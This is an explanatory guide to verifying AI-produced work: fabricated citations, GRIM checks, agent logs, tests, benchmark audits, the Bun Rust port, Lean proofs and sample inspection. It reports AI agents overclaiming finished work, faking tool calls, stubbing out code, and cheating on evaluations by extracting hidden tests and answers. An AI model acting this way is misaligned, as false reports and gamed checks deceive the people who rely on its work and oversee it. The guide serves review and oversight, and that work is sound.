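Deloitte Australia refunded part of its fee for a report with problems that simple lookups could have caught. Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) commissioned Deloitte in December 2024 to review an IT system that automatically penalises jobseekers. Deloitte dated its final report 4 July 2025.

The first public doubts came from outside both organisations. A welfare academic contacted a journalist about "a significant number of errors", and the journalist's enquiry is among the documents that DEWR released under freedom-of-information law. The journalist questioned references to works by Lisa Burton Crawford, including a supposed book cited with a publisher, year and page numbers. An email of 27 August in DEWR's *Documents Released Under FOI* records another enquiry, about the court cases that Deloitte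 had cited.

A corrected version of Deloitte's report appeared on the department's website in early October. The original contained three nonexistent academic references and an invented quotation from a Federal Court judgment, according to Tadros and Karp (2025) in *Deloitte to refund government, admits using AI in $440k report*. The new version removed more than a dozen nonexistent references and footnotes. Unlike the original, it disclosed that Deloitte had used a set of tools built on GPT-4o, according to BusinessNow's *Deloitte caught using hallucinating AI in report for Australian Government*.

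Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its A$439,000 contract (Storyboard18, *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*, 2025). In an apology letter dated 14 October, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion".

A search in a library catalogue would probably have exposed the nonexistent works within minutes. If the judgment was real, a reviewer could have caught the invented quotation only by opening the judgment and searching for the quoted words, because a lookup would have confirmed only that the judgment existed. Readers had no reason to accept any argument that rested on those sources, though these errors don't show that Deloitte's findings about the penalty system were wrong.

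### Recomputing figures

A reviewer who has the raw data can recompute the figures that matter most to the decision. The reviewer should first check the number of rows and the exclusions, because a correct formula gives a wrong answer on the wrong rows. Suppose a report gives an average order of £52, from 1,250 orders worth £65,000. The division is correct, but the file lists 50 orders twice, which adds £5,000. Without the duplicates, the average is £60,000 ÷ 1,200, or £50. Rerunning the AI's script would produce £52 again, so the reviewer should write a separate calculation, even a rough one in a spreadsheet.

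Without the raw data, the reviewer can still check whether the published figures agree with one another. Subtotals should add up to the total, and an overall average should lie between the averages of the groups. If sales rose from £4.0 million to £4.6 million, the text should report a 15% increase. These checks take a few minutes and need no cooperation from the submitter. They can show that two figures conflict but not which one is wrong.

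### Averages that cannot occur

*The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) describes a way to find impossible averages. GRIM is short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means. If 20 people answer a question with whole numbers from 1 to 5, their answers add up to a whole number, so the mean, which is that total divided by 20, must be a multiple of 0.05. A reported mean of 3.47 is impossible, because a total of 69 gives 3.45 and a total of 70 gives 3.50.

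For a mean *M* reported to two decimal places and *n* whole-number answers, the possible totals satisfy:

(*M* − 0.005) × *n* ≤ total < (*M* + 0.005) × *n*

If this range contains no whole number, the mean fails the test. For 3.47 and 20 answers, the range runs from 69.3 to 69.5, so it fails. Small changes in how the researchers collected the answers can reverse the result:

| How the mean of 3.47 arose | Range for the total | Result |
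|---|---|---|
| 20 people, one question | 69.3 to 69.5 | Impossible |
| 19 people, because one left the question blank | 65.835 to 66.025 | Possible (66) |
| 20 people, average of three questions | 207.9 to 208.5 | Possible (208) |
| 100 people, one question | 346.5 to 347.5 | Possible (347) |

Before calling a mean wrong, a reviewer has to know how many answers went into it, whether they were whole numbers, and how the author rounded the result. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, a 2026 preprint, recounts a dispute over a study of whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic called several means impossible, assuming that each participant had given one rating per smell. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings. With that many ratings, some of those means are possible.

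The test catches fewer errors as samples grow. A mean of 20 answers can have only 20 of the 100 possible two-digit endings, so the test would catch about 80% of random errors. With 75 answers, it would catch about 25%, and with 100 or more, practically every two-decimal mean passes. The test is more likely to catch at least one error when the same work contains several. Brown and Heathers calculate that if an article with 75 participants contains six mistyped means, the chance that all six pass is 17.8%.

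With percentages, the same test works on larger groups. If 847 people answered a survey and a report says that 29.1% agreed, the figure is wrong, since 246 people would be 29.0% and 247 would be 29.2%.

Brown and Heathers applied the GRIM test to 260 recent psychology articles. Of the 71 they could test, 36 had at least one inconsistent mean and 16 had more than one. They asked for the data behind 21 of these articles and received nine datasets. All nine articles had at least one reporting error, and two needed extensive corrections. These articles predate modern language models, so a failed test is not evidence that AI produced the work.

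A failure also doesn't show what the true mean was, or whether someone mistyped a number, gave the wrong sample size or invented the result. A pass is even weaker evidence. With 20 answers, a false report of 3.45 would pass even if the true mean was 3.20, because 20 answers can average 3.45.

### Comparing an agent's report with its log

An agent that edits files or runs commands usually ends with a summary of its work. Reviewers can check each statement in the summary by looking for evidence that establishes it in the log of the agent's actions, the output of each command and the changes to the files. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* recommends this and names three problems to look for: certainty about something the agent could not verify, errors that the summary leaves out, and reports of work that never happened.

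Agents claim to have done work they haven't, and they do so often enough to matter. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, such as the code of a payment service or a set of mathematical proofs. They planted defects in the files and used the logs to determine which files each agent had opened. They were lenient, crediting an agent with a whole file if it had seen a single line found nowhere else. A language model then compared each agent's report with the record of files it had opened.

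| What happened in 1,140 runs | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| It skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| It skipped files and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| It skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew that the review was incomplete. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects at 1.8 times the rate of agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues chose demanding tasks because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates don't apply to agents' work in general.

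A reviewer can easily check whether an agent read its assigned files by marking each file whose contents appear in the log. A file name in a command isn't enough, since the command may have returned nothing. Opening a file also doesn't guarantee a good review. Agents failed to report a defect about 17% of the time even when they had seen all the lines needed to identify it.

Real projects produce less extreme but still high figures. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 agents' reports from developers who had agreed to share their sessions publicly. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports. Their definition includes claims that go beyond the evidence, even if they might be true. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported,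 the most common problem was overstated success. The agents had often done real work:

| Agent's claim | What the records showed |
|---|---|
| A code check came out "All clean" | The command had filtered out everything except a summary line, and a later check found a formatting error |
| The live service was "deployed and healthy" | The health result belonged to an older version |
| A fix was "already on that PR" | The team had merged the pull request over an hour before the agent wrote the fix |
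| The task was "Done", with 225 tests passed | The agent had sent the changes to the wrong branch |

In each case, a reviewer who only confirmed that the log contained a successful command would have accepted the claim. The reviewer also needed to check which version the result applied to, where the work had gone and whether the agent had hidden part of the output. The order of events also matters. *AgentSWE* (2026) describes a report in which GPT-5.6 Sol said its final code had worked in two trial cases, although the final file differed from every version it had run. Comparing the times of the last edit and the last test would reveal this.

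In *AgentSWE*, the records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, but they suggest checking claims of success before admissions of failure.

An AI model can make the first comparison between a report and its logs. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra the reports and logs and asked it to find unfaithful claims. It found 60% of those the researchers had marked. With a more detailed procedure built around common kinds of false claim, it found 87%, and 91% of the claims it flagged were correctly flagged. The researchers warn that they and the model may have made some of the same errors. The model also missed about one in eight marked claims even with the detailed procedure, so a person should check any claim on which a decision depends.

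Like other records of how work was made, the log should come from a system that the agent doing the work can't write to. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### What looking things up cannot settle

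Data can be false and still consistent. A generator can make up 20 whole numbers, submit them as survey answers and report their correct mean. That mean will pass both recomputation and the GRIM test. To find out whether the survey took place, a reviewer needs evidence that the submitter did not produce, such as the survey platform's records or confirmation from a few respondents. If an agent submits code, the reviewer can run it themselves.

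A real, relevant source can also be wrong. Reviewers may trace a figure to a published paper that copied it from a less reliable source. Sakai and colleagues point out that even citation indexes may contain fabricated entries, which is a reason to open the document itself rather than rely on its listing.

Omissions are harder to find because they leave no claim to look up. Reviewers can find some by comparing the work with an independent list of what it should contain. Smyth and colleagues could identify the agents that did not report skipped files because they knew which files they had assigned. A reviewer can also compare the months in a sales file with the calendar, or check whether a summary mentions the errors in a log. A separate search may find studies missing from a literature review. But no such list exists for the alternatives that a strategy paper should have considered, so the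 reviewer has to know the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

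## Testing work by running it, and checking proofs by machine

A reviewer can run a program to see what it does, and a mathematician can check a proof by writing it in a formal language and having a computer verify it. Neither check depends on how the work looks, but a test shows only how a program behaves on one input, and a machine-checked proof establishes only one exact statement. A person still has to judge whether that input or statement is the one that matters.

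### What a passed test establishes

A test runs a program on a chosen input and checks whether the result is right. The *test oracle* is whatever is used to judge the result. It can be a figure worked out by hand, the output of an older program, a rule that all correct answers obey, or a person looking at the screen. A passed test shows that the program satisfied this oracle on this input and this machine. To conclude anything about other inputs, the reviewer needs a reason to think the program treats them the same way.

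Suppose a personnel manager asks an AI for a function that calculates the median salary. The median is the middle value when the values are in order. If there is an even number of values, the usual convention is to average the middle two, so the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5. The generated function instead returns the upper of the two, which is 3. It is always right for lists of odd length, because they have only one middle value. A reviewer who tests it on lists of 3, 5 and 101 salaries will therefore miss the error, and testing more odd-length lists won't reveal it.

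Whether 3 is wrong depends on what the manager wanted. Python's standard library includes a function that returns the upper middle value, for people who need a median that is one of the values in their data. The code doesn't show which median the manager meant, so the oracle has to come from her or from the purpose of the work.

### Finding faults without knowing the answers

Working out expected results by hand is slow, and for a complicated program nobody may know them. In *property-based testing*, the tester states a property that every correct result must have, and software generates hundreds of random inputs to look for a result that lacks it. An obvious property of the median is that it lies between the smallest and largest values. The faulty function always returns a value from the list, so it passes this test however many lists the software tries.

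Another property is that negating every number in a list negates its median. The faulty function returns 3 for 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it should return −3 for the negated list. In order, that list is −4, −3, −2, −1, and the function returns the upper middle value, −2. The results don't match because negation reverses the order of the values, which turns the upper middle value into the lower one. The test therefore fails, and the tester finds the fault without knowing that the correct median of the original list is 2.5.

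*Differential testing* gives the same inputs to two programs that should do the same job and compares their outputs. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, the generated function returns 3 and a spreadsheet's median function returns 2.5. The difference doesn't show which program is wrong, and the test misses a mistake that both programs share.

Each of these checks can miss a fault that another one finds. A function that returns the mean instead of the median shows this:

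| Check | Correct median | Upper middle value | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 9 gives 2 | Pass | Pass | Fail (4) |
| The result lies between the minimum and maximum | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Negating 1, 2, 3, 4 negates the result | Pass | Fail (−2, not −3) | Pass |
| The result for 1, 2, 3, 4 matches a spreadsheet's median | Pass | Fail (3, not 2.5) | Pass |

*Mutation testing* checks the tests. Software makes small deliberate changes to a working program and reruns the tests on each changed version, called a mutant. If the tests still pass, the mutant survives, and the tests could not have caught that mistake. For example, removing the averaging step from a correct median function produces the faulty function above. This mutant survives tests that use only odd-length lists, so the tester learns that an even-length list is missing. Some mutants survive because the change never affects the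 output, and a person has to separate these from real gaps in the tests.

When a submitter attaches 400 generated tests, mutation testing shows which mistakes the tests can detect. A reviewer without mutation testing software can break an important line of code by hand and see whether any test fails, which usually takes a few minutes.

Random inputs are also poor at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one input in 10,000 has about a 90% chance of going undetected in 1,000 random tests. Testers therefore add inputs they have reason to suspect, such as an empty list, a single salary or a list with missing values.

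### Who writes the tests and who sees them

If the same AI writes the median function and its tests, one test may well list 3 as the median of 1, 2, 3, 4, instead of 2.5. The code passes that test, and the test makes the mistake look deliberate. Such tests can catch code that departs from the AI's interpretation of the task, but not errors in the interpretation.

Generating the tests in a new session from the request alone helps somewhat, because the model then can't run the code and copy its output into the tests as the expected result. But the same model may misread the same ambiguous sentence again. Test cases that don't come from the model are safer. For example, the manager could supply last year's salary file and the median the company published at the time.

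Reviewers should withhold some tests from the generator. A generator that can see a test can adjust the code until it passes, or even hard-code the expected answer. A withheld test shows whether the code works on cases it wasn't fitted to. Once a reviewer reports that the code failed a withheld test and asks for a fix, the generator can fit the code to that test too, so the reviewer needs a new one. Withheld tests must check only the requested behavior, or they will reject correct work.

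### Tests that reject correct code

Developers of AI models have run into this last problem on a large scale. SWE-bench is a collection of real programming problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a problem's description and the code from before the fix, and has to write a change. To succeed, the change must pass tests that the model hasn't seen. Some of these fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that nothing else has broken. Many of the original tests were unfair, so OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 problems, and in 2024 published 500 of the problems as SWE-bench Verified.

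The experts still missed many faults. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI chose because its o3 model did not consistently solve them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and 59.4% of the 138 turned out to have serious faults in their tests or description. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation detail, in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. OpenAI's summary says that the tests reject correct solutions in the whole 59.4%, but its breakdown clearly supports this only for the first two groups, which make up 54.3%.

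One problem required a change to pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a correct solution that used another name would fail before the tests checked anything. Another problem came from a pull request that fixed three separate faults in a mathematics library. The tests cover all three, but the description covers only one, so models often fixed that fault correctly and still failed.

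The 59.4% can't be applied to all 500 problems, because it comes from problems that a good model kept failing, and unfair tests are one reason for such failures. It amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 are also faulty. Even 16% is well above the 5% to 10% estimated by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

Unfair tests can also reward models for having seen the answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model mentioned this parameter in its written reasoning, along with roughly which version of the software had introduced it. The projects and their fixes are public, and OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details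 of the description for at least some problems.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed these more closely, and a researcher made the final decision that 200 were broken, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Software engineers, five to each task, put the number at 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The reviewers did not examine the unflagged tasks in the same depth, so more may be broken.

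Some of these tests checked too little, so they let an incomplete fix pass. The engineers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. A reviewer who looks only at failures will never notice this kind of fault.

The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If models could pass a broken task only when its tests were too lenient, no model could score above about 77%, so some of the passes probably came from lucky guesses or knowledge of the original fix. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' change histories. OpenAI has some interest in showing that its models failed because of unfair tests, but its finding that models had seen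 the answers also makes its own scores less credible.

A reviewer who sees a test fail has reason to read the test before rejecting the work. If the test requires something that the request doesn't mention and a competent person wouldn't infer, the test is wrong.

### Whether maintainers would accept code that passes

Fair tests can still leave out most of what a project needs from a change. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. In 38% of attempts, it passed the withheld tests written by the projects' developers. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results by hand and judged none ready to merge.

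Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one still got the core function wrong. METR estimated that these four would take an average of 26 minutes to fix. The original developers had needed an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent had saved some work but had not finished it. These are rough estimates from a very small sample, and METR's staff, not the projects' developers, judged the work.

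In a larger study, METR (2026) paid four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 AI-written changes, of which 265 had passed the SWE-bench tests. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change. It also included 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of these. Maintainers evidently differ in what they accept, so METR divided the acceptance rates for AI work by 68%. A model whose changes they accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

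Even after this adjustment, maintainers would have declined to merge roughly half of the changes that passed. Averaged over five models, the adjusted acceptance rate was about 24 percentage points below the test pass rate. The maintainers objected to some changes because of their style or a breach of project conventions, but other changes broke existing code or didn't solve the problem. Redundant code also passes tests as easily as any other code.

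METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. The agents had one attempt each, while the human changes in the comparison had already been revised after comments. The maintainers also lacked their usual automated checks, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The finding still shows that a test result can leave a lot for the reviewer to do, at least with these models and projects.

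METR's maintainers found a valid patch that the tests had wrongly rejected in only 1 of 27 problems. This result and OpenAI's audit can both be right, despite seeming to conflict. OpenAI selected problems that a strong model kept failing, and checked whether the tests could reject a correct solution. METR checked whether particular failed patches should be merged, and many bad patches also fail unfair tests.

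### Models that attack the test

METR also estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had run with the same basic setup. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model's trial submissions included code that revealed information about the withheld tests. In another, the model extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

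The estimate depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts:

| How METR scores detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

METR considers none of these figures robust. Scoring cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if no shortcut had existed. Undetected cheating would inflate the estimate. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, that the model was probably not far ahead of its competitors. OpenAI had the right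 to review METR's post before publication, though METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

An AI agent can pass a test by solving the task or by getting around the test, and the result looks the same either way. Reviewers should keep withheld tests and expected answers on a system that the agent can't reach. They should also compare the test files before and after the agent's work, in case it deleted or weakened any tests, and rerun the tests on a clean copy of the project.

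### The port of Bun to Rust

When new code only has to behave like an existing program, the old program's tests are an unusually good way to check it. Bun is a popular program for running software written in JavaScript and TypeScript. Most of it was written in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to manage memory themselves, and its developers kept having to fix crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had AI agents translate the Zig code into Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many such errors. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how they did it. Sumner is not a neutral source, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used an early version of its model Claude Fable 5 for the translation.

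In 11 days, about 64 copies of the model working at once turned 535,496 lines of Zig into a pull request that added over a million lines. Two more copies checked each change, with instructions to look for reasons it was wrong. Sumner read much of the code himself, but he relied mainly on Bun's roughly 60,000 existing tests, which made more than a million individual comparisons on each operating system. As the software developer Willison (2026) points out, these tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version as well as the old.

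On the first full run, 972 test files had failures. Sumner merged the port only when every test passed on every platform. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any tests, and that he checked they were running.

This is much better evidence than a pass on tests the agents wrote themselves. The suite existed before the port, so it could not repeat the agents' misunderstandings of the Zig code. But the agents could see the tests and revised the code until it passed, so the result is weaker evidence than a pass on withheld tests. They also took shortcuts when a check allowed it. When Sumner told them to get all the parts to compile, they replaced functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins, which a compiler accepts but a test of what the functions do should fail.

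At least one improvement also caused a test to fail. The test fed Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and checked that it returned an error message instead of crashing. The Rust version used less memory at each level and read the file successfully, so it failed the test.

After the merge, developers found 19 regressions, features that had worked in the Zig version but no longer did. In terms of mutation testing, these were mutants that survived more than a million comparisons. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently, which a reviewer comparing the two by eye could easily miss. For example, one line both checked a condition and added a file to a list that Bun needed for updating web pages during development. Zig always runs that line, but in Rust the matching command is removed from the release version, along with everything inside it. The feature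 therefore worked in the debugging version and failed in the release version, so testers should run their tests on the version they intend to release.

Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272. Some real projects exceeded the lower limit, but a typical test project would be far too small to reach it.

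Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, objects to the whole approach. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026), he asks why a test suite that had let so many bugs through in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of "unreviewed slop". "Unreviewed" is unfair if Sumner's account is right, although copies of the model that wrote the code did most of the reviewing. Kelley's doubt about the test suite is reasonable, because a suite that missed a memory error in the Zig version could miss a similar one in the Rust version, and the agents did carry over at least one old mistake.

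Sumner needed the test suite to show that the new version of Bun did what the old one did. It is more useful for that than for showing that Bun was free of bugs. For memory errors he could rely partly on the Rust compiler, but about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the compiler can't guarantee that memory is handled correctly.

Sumner did not consider the passing tests enough for a release. His team went through 11 rounds of AI security review and set up *fuzzing*, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs, mainly to see whether it crashes. The parts of Bun that read files ran 100 billion times, which led to about 15 fixes. Crashes are easy to detect automatically, but checking for them misses wrong answers that don't cause a crash.

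Prisma, a company that runs customers' programs on its servers, tested the Rust version of Bun under its own workload before adopting it. It did not try to decide whether an automatically translated program could be trusted in general. The new version passed Prisma's tests and the old one failed them. That was a sensible basis for Prisma's decision, though someone who uses other parts of Bun would need other tests. The 19 regressions are only the known ones, and nobody can calculate what share of the port's mistakes the suite caught without knowing the total.

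### What a proof checker verifies

Even a million comparisons cover only some of the possible inputs. A correct mathematical proof can cover all of them, but referees sometimes miss errors in long proofs. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI systems can write mathematical statements and proofs for a computer to check. A small program at its centre, the *kernel*, rejects a proof unless every step follows by fixed logical rules from the definitions and from *axioms*, the basic assumptions that Lean accepts without proof.

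Proofs in Lean often come from complicated software that searches for the right steps, and increasingly from language models. Neither has to be reliable, because Lean's kernel checks whatever they produce, and the quality of the accompanying explanation doesn't affect the result. A reviewer has to trust the kernel, but it is far smaller than the software around it, and the reviewer can recheck a proof with a separate checker in case the kernel has a bug.

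An author can leave a gap in a Lean proof by writing `sorry`, and Lean will accept the missing step with a warning. An author can also add an axiom, which may be the very statement that needs proving. A reviewer can check for both in a minute, because Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including any gap left with `sorry`. Ordinary mathematics uses a few standard axioms, and anything else on the list needs an explanation.

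### Why people still have to read the statement

A theorem can be true without saying anything. In Lean, this one passes:

```
theorem strange (n : Nat) (h1 : n < 3) (h2 : n > 5) : n = 1000 := by omega
```

It states that if a whole number *n* is less than 3 and greater than 5, then *n* is 1000. The last word calls a built-in arithmetic procedure, which detects that the two assumptions contradict each other. The proof is valid, and the theorem has no counterexample because no number is both below 3 and above 5. The same assumptions would also prove that *n* is 7, or that it is both even and odd.

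The contradiction here is obvious, but others can be harder to see. One example is the claim that if a continuous function on the interval from 0 to 1, endpoints included, takes arbitrarily large values, then it is constant. This is also true but empty, because every continuous function on such an interval has a maximum, so none meets the condition. In a research paper, the conflicting assumptions may be spread over several definitions on different pages.

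A reviewer can ask for an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once, and Lean can verify it. No such example exists for the theorem above. An example proves that the assumptions are consistent, but the theorem may still establish very little if only trivial examples satisfy them.

Definitions can also differ from what a reader expects. Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and include no negatives, so Lean defines 2 − 3 as 0 for them. In Lean's mathematical library, 1 ÷ 0 is also 0. These conventions are convenient and harmless to people who know them, but a formula that looks familiar may have a different meaning in Lean than in a textbook.

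The median function would have the same problem. An author could define the median in Lean as the upper middle value and prove that the function returns it for every list. The proof would cover the even-length lists that the tests left out, but the misreading would now be in the definition. Reviewers can test a definition much as they would test a program. For example, they could ask for a proof that the median of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, or that negating a list negates its median. Neither can be proved here, because both statements are false under the author's definition.

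For an important theorem, a second person could write the Lean statement from the manuscript without seeing the first version, and someone could then try to prove the two versions equivalent. This is differential testing applied to statements. It takes an expert's time and, like other differential tests, misses a misreading that both people share.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts from a model it had not released, and announced them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (2026). Many have formal proofs in Lean. The collection includes a result about the Riemann zeta function, which is central to the study of prime numbers, and a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, an open problem in geometry. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026), OpenAI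 says the results without formal proofs could contain errors.

A specialist has to referee the manuscripts without Lean proofs line by line, which is unnecessary for proofs that the kernel has accepted. Suppose, for illustration, that a full review takes ten working days and a year has 220 of them. One person would then need about 33 years to do 722 full reviews. If half of the manuscripts had Lean proofs and each of those took only one day, the total would fall to about 18 years, with over 16 of them spent on the half without proofs. Formal proofs could therefore save a great deal of refereeing, but reviewers would still have to choose which of the other manuscripts to read.

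The reviewer would spend the one day checking the theorem's statement. They would build the Lean files from a clean copy, list the axioms behind the main theorem, and compare that theorem with the one in the manuscript's abstract, because the Lean file may prove only a special case or one step of the argument. They would then check the definitions, spending most time on those written for this manuscript, since those in Lean's shared library have had many users who might have noticed a mistake. An AI that wrote both the manuscript and the Lean statement could have made the same error in each, just as it could with a program and its tests.

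A Lean proof of one result is also little evidence for another manuscript in the same collection. If the model tried to formalise all its results and failed with some, wrong results could be more common among the failures than in the collection as a whole. But a correct proof can also be hard to formalise because it uses mathematics not yet in Lean's library. A reviewer therefore can't tell from a missing Lean proof whether the result is wrong or just hard to formalise, unless OpenAI or whoever wrote the formalisation explains where the attempt stopped.

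## Checking a sample instead of everything

A reviewer who can't check all 722 of OpenAI's manuscripts, or all 400 claims in a long report, can check a random sample. From the errors in the sample, the reviewer can estimate the most errors the whole batch could plausibly contain. The sample doesn't show which unchecked items are wrong, so it suits decisions about the whole batch, such as whether to accept a report or send it back.

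### Units, defects and populations

The *unit* is whatever the reviewer checks one at a time, such as a claim, a citation, a file or a whole output. The *population* is all the units the reviewer wants to draw a conclusion about. Before starting, the reviewer also has to decide what counts as a defect, such as a claim that its source doesn't support, because it is tempting to excuse a defect after finding it.

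The error rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured per claim or per report. If 1% of claims are wrong and the errors are independent, about 63% of reports with 100 claims contain at least one wrong claim. "99% accurate" and "most reports contain an error" can therefore describe the same work.

The reviewer numbers the units and uses a random number generator to pick the sample. The first 60 claims are not a random sample, and neither are 60 that caught the reviewer's eye or that the AI suggested. The reviewer then checks each sampled unit against its source or data, as described earlier.

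Some sources will be behind a paywall or missing. *AS 2315*, the audit-sampling standard from the PCAOB, which regulates company auditors in the US, has a sensible rule for this. The auditor asks whether the conclusion would change if all the items they couldn't examine were wrong. If it would, they have to look for other evidence.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose a share *p* of the claims in a report is wrong. A claim drawn at random is right with probability 1 − *p*, and *n* such claims are all right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, the reviewer rules out any value of *p* that would produce a clean sample less than 5% of the time. The largest value left satisfies (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives:

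upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For 60 checks the bound is about 4.9%, so a report with 400 claims could still contain about 19 wrong ones. That number is slightly too high because the formula doesn't account for the reviewer never drawing the same claim twice, and correcting for this gives 18. For a quick estimate, 3 ÷ *n* is close enough once *n* is above about 30.

The formula also assumes that the reviewer recognises every wrong claim in the sample. If the reviewer recognises only a fraction *d* of wrong claims, each check finds one with probability *p* × *d*, so the reviewer has to divide the bound by *d*.

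| Checks, all clean | Upper bound if reviewers catch every defect | Upper bound if they catch 70% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 37% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 7.0% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The 4.9% bound after 60 clean checks is an upper limit, so the report may have no errors at all. One wrong claim among the 60 raises the bound to 7.7%, and two raise it to about 10%. Correcting those two claims doesn't bring the bound back to 4.9%, because the errors are also evidence about the claims nobody checked.

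### Deciding whether to accept a batch

Factories had this problem long before AI. Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how a buyer could accept or refuse a batch of goods after inspecting only part of it. In *acceptance sampling*, the inspector decides beforehand how many items to check and how many defects to allow, and accepts the batch if the sample doesn't exceed that limit. Inspectors used such plans widely for military supplies in the Second World War.

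A plan has two error rates, which correspond to false acceptance and false rejection. Dodge and Romig (1941), in *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables*, call them the consumer's risk and the producer's risk. Three plans show how they trade off, assuming that reviewers catch every defect:

| Plan | A batch with 5% defects passes | A batch with 1% defects passes |
|---|---|---|
| 60 checks, no defects allowed | 4.6% of the time | 55% of the time |
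| 93 checks, one defect allowed | 5.0% | 76% |
| 60 checks, then 60 more with none allowed if there was exactly one defect | 5.3% | 73% |

Going from 60 checks to 93 does not make the reviewer more likely to catch the bad batch, but it reduces how often they wrongly reject the good batch from 45% to 24%. The last plan, a simple case of what Dodge and Romig call double sampling, achieves nearly the same results with an average of about 80 checks for a good batch, because the reviewer needs the extra 60 checks only a third of the time.

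If a failed sample means checking the whole batch, a plan that allows no defects in the sample can require more checking than one that takes a larger sample and allows a few. Dodge and Romig compared plans for batches of 1,000 parts, of which 0.45% were normally defective. Each plan would pass a batch with 3% defects one time in ten. The plan that sampled 75 parts and allowed no defects failed 29% of ordinary batches, so inspectors examined an average of 340 parts per batch. The plan that sampled 170 parts and allowed up to two defects failed only 4%, and the average was 205.

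People already use such plans on generated work. *Legal Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) checked 50 random examples from each dataset of generated legal calculations and rechecked the whole dataset if any of them contained an error. By the formulas above, this rule would trigger a full recheck for about 40% of datasets with a 1% error rate, and would pass about 8% of datasets with a 5% error rate.

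No single level of risk, 5% included, is right for every batch. Hald (1978), in *On the statistical theory of sampling inspection by attributes*, objects to plans that fix the two risks without considering batch size and other circumstances. A 5% chance of passing bad work may be acceptable for ten internal summaries but far too high for 10,000 letters to patients.

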